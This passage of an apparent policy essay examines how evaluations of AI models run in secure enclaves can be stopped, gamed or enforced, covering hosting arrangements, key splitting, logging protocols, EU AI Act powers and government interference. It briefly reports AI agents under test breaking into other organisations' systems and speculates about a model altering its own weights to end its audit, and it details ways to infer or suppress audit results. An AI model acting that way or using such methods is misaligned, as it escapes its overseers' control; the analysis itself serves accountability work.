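The working paper also suggests a way to clear the storage. The inspectors fill a machine's memory and disks with random data, then request random pieces of it. If the machine returns them correctly and fast enough, it had no room left for anything else. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the memory of a large group of servers and hours for their disks. A neutral host would then not have to shred expensive hardware after every audit. The method may miss areas of a disk that nobody can overwrite, which Cankaya leaves as an open question, and a 32-byte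 key would fit in such an area.

Cankaya also points out that a failed check may be an accident, and that a cheater can claim it was one. The same is true of a torn seal or a camera that goes dark for a minute. The contract should specify beforehand which of these events cancel the result and who pays for repeating the audit. Otherwise the two sides will argue about it once they know the score and each has an interest in whether it stands.

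### What a routine audit can afford

These designs come from agreements between nuclear powers, where a mistake could endanger a country's security. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept verification only if it costs less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%.

If a server with eight GPUs costs $300,000 and a guard costs $50 an hour, posting one guard from each side around the clock for a week costs $16,800. That is nearly 6% of the price of one server, so a small audit could just afford it. Dismantling five servers beyond repair would cost $1.5 million, or five times the price of the server under audit. In an audit of 100 servers, the guards cost less than 0.1% of the price of the hardware and the five dismantled servers cost 5%. Random selection is therefore affordable mainly in large audits, where it also gives the least protection. MacArthur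 and colleagues warn that it can become "cumbersome and expensive".

If the auditor only wants to rule out interposers, dismantling the server doesn't have to destroy anything. A technician can open it, pull out the memory modules, photograph the slots and put everything back. For a test of benchmark scores like the one in the Gemini pilot, the two sides could do this before and after the audit, seal the case and point the auditor's camera at it. This would take perhaps a day, and a host who wanted to cheat would then have to attack the chip itself or have stolen its key beforehand.

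Full joint custody makes sense when the weights or tests would be dangerous in the wrong hands, or when a government will license or ban a model based on its score. Even then, the two sides would probably want a permanent cage that they could use for many audits. Norway and the United Kingdom reported that delegates at their 2011 workshop discussed the nuclear equivalent, a building designed for inspections, and thought it might help but could be prohibitively expensive. A cage with a few servers is far cheaper than a plant for dismantling warheads, and most of the expense would be staff time. The 2024 pilot on Microsoft's cloud took less than half an hour, whereas two teams that have to meet at a cage, check each other's seals and watch a server start would need days.

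## Who can stop the audit

The host can stop the audit by cutting off the enclave's electricity, network connection or processor time. An enclave protects the data in its memory, but it depends on the computer around it for all three, so AMD doesn't promise that an enclave will stay available. A power cut can also stop the audit, even if two teams guard the server around the clock.

A host can stop an audit without shutting off the hardware. Its hypervisor controls how much processor time the enclave gets, so the host can slow the tests until a deadline passes. At the speed of the Cambridge prototype, a test that needed a million tokens would take more than six days, compared with 83 minutes on an ordinary graphics processor. By withholding processor time, a host could cause a similar delay and blame the equipment. It could also let the tests finish, then cut the network connection before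 the enclave publishes the result.

### Four ways to refuse

A party can stop an audit by switching off the machine, withholding the key that decrypts the weights, refusing to approve the code the other side wants to run, or taking too long. The table shows who can do each.

| Way to stop the audit | Developer hosts | Regulator hosts | Neutral party hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the machine | Developer | Regulator | Neutral party, and whoever rents the machine |
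| Withhold the key to the weights | Developer | Developer, unless it has already given up control of the key | Developer, with the same exception |
| Refuse to approve code | Developer and auditor | Developer and regulator | Developer and auditor |
| Delay | Developer and auditor | Developer and regulator | All three |

A developer that keeps the key to its encrypted weights can refuse an audit even in a regulator's building, because the regulator can't open the file without it. Once the enclave has the key, the developer can't take it back, and whoever controls the machine decides whether the tests continue. A developer that hosts the audit can therefore stop it before or during the run, while one that sends its weights elsewhere mostly has to refuse beforehand.

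The developer could give up part of this veto by splitting the key. A method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 can divide a key into three shares, so that any two can rebuild it but one alone reveals nothing. If the developer, the regulator and a trustee each held one share, the regulator and trustee could start an audit without the developer. But this would also make it easier for someone else to take the weights. The regulator and trustee could rebuild the key for another purpose, and a regulator that hosts the machine already has the encrypted weights. They could promise to send their shares only to an enclave that passes attestation, but a host able to forge attestation reports would receive the shares too.

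For a dangerous model, it is probably better to let the developer keep its key and to impose heavy penalties if it refuses the audit. Many countries treat refusing a breath test as an offense in itself. A regulator with similar powers could bar a model from sale if its developer withheld the key.

A developer's refusal to approve code can be hard to penalize because it is sometimes justified. In Trask and colleagues' scheme, the enclave runs code only if both sides approve it. The developer needs this veto because test code could leak the model's weights, but the developer could also block a difficult test by calling it a security risk. Trask and colleagues hope for standard procedures that need almost no human work, which would give the developer fewer chances to object. Until those exist, the contract could send disputes to an independent engineer, who would have a few days to decide whether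 the code can leak the weights.

The easiest way to stop an audit is to delay it. Charnock and colleagues point out that secure enclaves still require all parties to be online at once, so one absent team can hold up the others. They found that the time outside evaluators get before a model's release ranges from none to more than 20 working days, and that longer evaluations can interfere with a developer's release schedule. A developer with a launch date might therefore prefer an audit that starts late and ends early. The EU waited about three months for access to Anthropic's strongest model, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). Access this late is of little use to officials who want to know about a model's dangers before it goes on sale.

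### The launching party's switch

Both the party that launches the enclave and the company that owns the machine can turn the enclave off. Trask and colleagues call this the launching party's "one special privilege", which is reasonable when comparing the developer with the auditor but leaves out the machine's owner. They also call the launching party the hosting party when it has only rented a machine from a cloud company.

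If a government institute rents a server from Google, the institute can end the audit through its account. Google can also end it by suspending the account, shutting down the server or disconnecting it. In the Gemini pilot, Google could have stopped the tests whichever side launched the enclave. An auditor that launches the enclave itself keeps the developer from using the account to end the audit, but it can't make the host keep the server running.

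Whoever verifies the attestation can also block the audit, even without access to the machine. In the pilot, Google's services did this verification. If such a service stopped responding, a careful auditor or developer would have to withhold its material because it could no longer check the enclave. The two sides can avoid this by each verifying the attestation report themselves or by naming a second service in advance.

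### Stopping only the bad runs

A party that can see how the tests are going can abort the runs that go badly, blame a technical fault and start again until one goes well. This is harder to notice than an outright refusal.

A developer that could run a test three times and keep the best score would gain a few points without improving the model, because a model's score varies by chance. Schnabl and colleagues ran the same compressed model on three differently configured machines, and it scored 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They attribute the smaller differences between these setups to random sampling, the way the model chooses its words.

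The effect is larger when there is a pass mark. If a model has a chance q of passing any one run by luck, its chance of passing at least once in n independent runs is

1 − (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>.

A model with a 10% chance of passing a single run has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five runs, 65% in ten and 88% in twenty. Someone who can see the score during the test can also stop bad runs early and fit more attempts into the same week. An auditor that wanted the model to fail could instead stop the runs that were going well and repeat the test until the model failed.

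The enclave is supposed to hide the score until the end, but a host may be able to guess it from the running time. Suppose a test has 500 dangerous questions, and a refusal takes 50 tokens while a harmful answer takes 500. A model that refuses every question produces 25,000 tokens. If it answers a fifth of them, it produces 70,000 and takes almost three times as long. The host could infer this without an interposer, from the server's power use.

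A developer may be able to stop the audit without hosting the hardware, because its serving code runs inside the enclave and handles every question and answer. Hidden code could count the harmful answers and crash after the tenth. The auditor would see a software failure, which is common with new equipment. The auditors in the Gemini pilot couldn't have ruled this out, because they couldn't read all of Google's code. Even a complete list of permitted operations wouldn't necessarily stop the code from crashing.

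The auditor can also stop the audit selectively. AVERI's staff graded Gemini's answers themselves, so they saw the answers before there was a score. If they had disliked the answers, they could have reported a problem with the prompts and asked for another run. Nothing suggests that they did, but a developer facing a hostile auditor would want the grading rules set in advance and the grading finished inside the enclave.

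Trask and colleagues also speculate about a model that tries to change its own weights or the software around it. They expect that the enclave's fingerprint would stop matching and the machine would halt at once. That would be a useful safety measure, but the model could then end its own audit by misbehaving. The report on such a run should record why the run stopped.

### Making an abandoned run count

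The remedy is to prevent the host from telling a bad run from a good one until it is too late to hide the result. The Cambridge protocol partly does this, since the enclave releases only one aggregated result after the tests finish. But that result passes through the host's network to reach the public log, so a host that can read the result can block it if it is bad.

An enclave also can't count its own restarts because, as Schnabl and colleagues note, enclaves have no persistent memory. Imamura requires the audit software to issue its certificate only after the audit completes successfully. This prevents certificates for half-finished tests, but it also means that ten abandoned audits leave no record. A ledger of certificates would reveal them only if it also recorded each audit's start.

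A safer procedure would register the audit before anyone could know how it was going.

1. The enclave enters the hashes of the model and the tests in a public log, which returns a signed receipt.
2. The developer and the auditor release their decryption keys only after they have seen the receipt.
3. The enclave runs the tests and keeps the machine busy until a fixed time, so that the running time reveals nothing.
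4. It encrypts the result, padded to a standard length, and sends it to the log, which returns a second receipt.
5. A trustee with the decryption key opens the result on an agreed date.

A log entry with a first receipt but no second one shows that somebody or something stopped the run. The host could still cut the network before step 4, but it wouldn't know the score when it did. A second trustee with a copy of the key would keep the first from suppressing the result.

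The auditor can count restarts more easily if its tests are secret. Each new enclave creates a new key pair, so the auditor has to send the tests again after each restart and knows how often it has done so. If the tests are public, the developer can run them on its own machines as often as it likes and submit the version of the model that does best. The log can't include those private runs, so the auditor would need some new questions.

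The two sides could also remove much of the luck by each contributing a random number before the audit starts. The enclave would combine the numbers into the seed that determines the model's random choices. Any repeated run would have to use the same seed, so it should give nearly the same answers, though small rounding differences between processors can still change a few.

If the developer hosts the hardware, counting an aborted run as a failure deters it from stopping the audit. If the regulator hosts, the same rule would let it fail any model by switching off the machine. The contract should therefore hold the party that controlled the failed part responsible for an unexplained stop. For example, the host would be responsible for the power supply and the developer for crashes in its serving code. If a neutral party hosts, a power failure should lead to a repeat at the host's expense,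 since neither the developer nor the auditor could have caused it alone.

Accidental failures also become common in large audits. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs. At that rate, a one-day audit has about a 0.4% chance of an interruption on one server with eight GPUs, and about a 32% chance on 100 such servers. A rule that failed the model after any interruption would be tolerable only for the smaller audit. A large audit could save its progress in encrypted form and resume, as long as each restart is logged and nobody has seen the answers so far.

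### What European law adds

A log can show that somebody refused or abandoned an audit, but the auditor needs a law or a contract to act on it. The EU's AI Act has the most developed rules. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office against the developers of the most advanced models.

Under Article 91, the European Commission can demand technical documentation and other information from a developer. If that information isn't enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through an API, source code or other technical means, and the request must set a deadline. Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's sale or withdraw it.

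According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to give access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. That would make withholding a decryption key an expensive way to avoid a bad score. But a fine takes time, because the Commission first has to send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can also cancel or reduce the fine.

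Detailed rules followed in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They address several of the ways to deny an audit:

- The Commission can ask for anything from an API to the weights, the hosting infrastructure and all the access that employees have.
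- It can set minimum speeds for the model's service, so a developer can't comply with a machine that takes a week to answer.
- The developer must give access without undue delay and without constraints that materially impede the evaluation.
- In urgent cases where a breach of the Act seems likely, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

The power to block a launch until the audit is over is the best remedy for delay, because a developer can then no longer stall the audit in order to launch before it ends.

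The regulation's access rules don't specify where the model must run. They mention access to the weights, which might support a request for a copy in a government building, but also access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, which suggests testing it where it already runs. A developer could argue that remote access satisfies the request, and the Commission would have to explain why its evaluation needs more.

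The law also has a gap when a third party hosts the hardware. The duty to give access and the fine for refusing it fall on the model's developer. A neutral data center that switched off the server would not be breaching that duty, so the audit contract would have to set its own penalty. The regulation requires independent experts to keep sensitive information available to the Commission, but a company that only owns the server may not count as one.

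Another rule could make selective stopping harder to detect. The Commission can require a developer to disable logs of the Commission's access to the model where this is necessary to keep the evaluation confidential. This protects the Commission's test questions, but a developer that has handed over its key wants a record of every use. A log of only hashes and start times would serve both purposes, so the Commission should leave such a log running.

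So far, publicly known enforcement has been milder. After AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' systems, the AI Office sent both companies requests for information, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* noted at the time that the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty. On 6 November the AI Office sent more questions. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that the companies had answered the first round and that investigations were possible, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). In late November, those questions were still the main enforcement news in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

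Some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover models that are still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, unless a model got out and affected the EU market. If they are right, a developer could lawfully refuse to let the AI Office audit an unfinished model, whoever hosts the machine.

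Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside AI companies, as Martino Lena (2026) mentions in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*. Such a team could see who switched off a server and report it the same day, but the developer would still be able to switch the server off.

### American laws and promises

American rules rely more on audits that the developer arranges. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. A legal duty makes refusal riskier, but the developer and the auditor would still have to agree on who hosts the machine, who holds the key and what happens if a run stops.

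As introduced in 2025, California bill SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and another California bill, AB 1405, would have created a state register of AI auditors. Registration could help a developer choose an auditor it trusts, but it wouldn't help an auditor whose server went offline.

The White House accord of September 2026 includes outside auditors among its commitments, but it is voluntary, so an auditor that lost access halfway through would have to rely on its own contract with the developer. That contract should require the developer to keep the audited version available until the run is complete, and let the auditor disclose publicly that it was cut off.

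### When a government intervenes

A government can end an audit even if the developer, the auditor and the host all want to finish it. The simplest way is to seize the hardware. In June 2011, FBI agents interested in one customer of the hosting company DigitalOne removed servers from a data center in Virginia, which also knocked unrelated websites offline. If police unplugged an audit server, the enclave's keys would disappear from its memory, so the audit would stop but the secrets would probably stay protected.

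Export rules can prevent an audit. In January 2025 the American government issued a rule that would have required licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. In May, just before companies had to comply, it said it would rescind the rule. A similar rule could keep an American developer from sending its weights to a regulator in Brussels, even if both agreed. Export controls on chips could keep the regulator from buying the servers. An audit in the developer's own American data center would be less exposed to these rules, since the weights would stay where they were.

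Governments can also order a cloud company to drop a customer. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on it. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. An auditor that rents its server from a foreign cloud company could lose its account in the same way, and an outage of a few days might take up all the time it had for the audit. An informal request can be enough, even without sanctions. The White House made such a request when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from Britain's AI Security Institute.

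An auditor can prepare by arranging a second host under another government. The developer would have to agree beforehand to release its key there, and may refuse because of the extra risk of theft. If the key belongs to an American company and the American government forbids its release, servers in other countries do not help. The EU could still ask the developer, under Article 93, to restrict or withdraw the model in the EU market. That would penalize a company for obeying its own government, and European customers would lose the model too.
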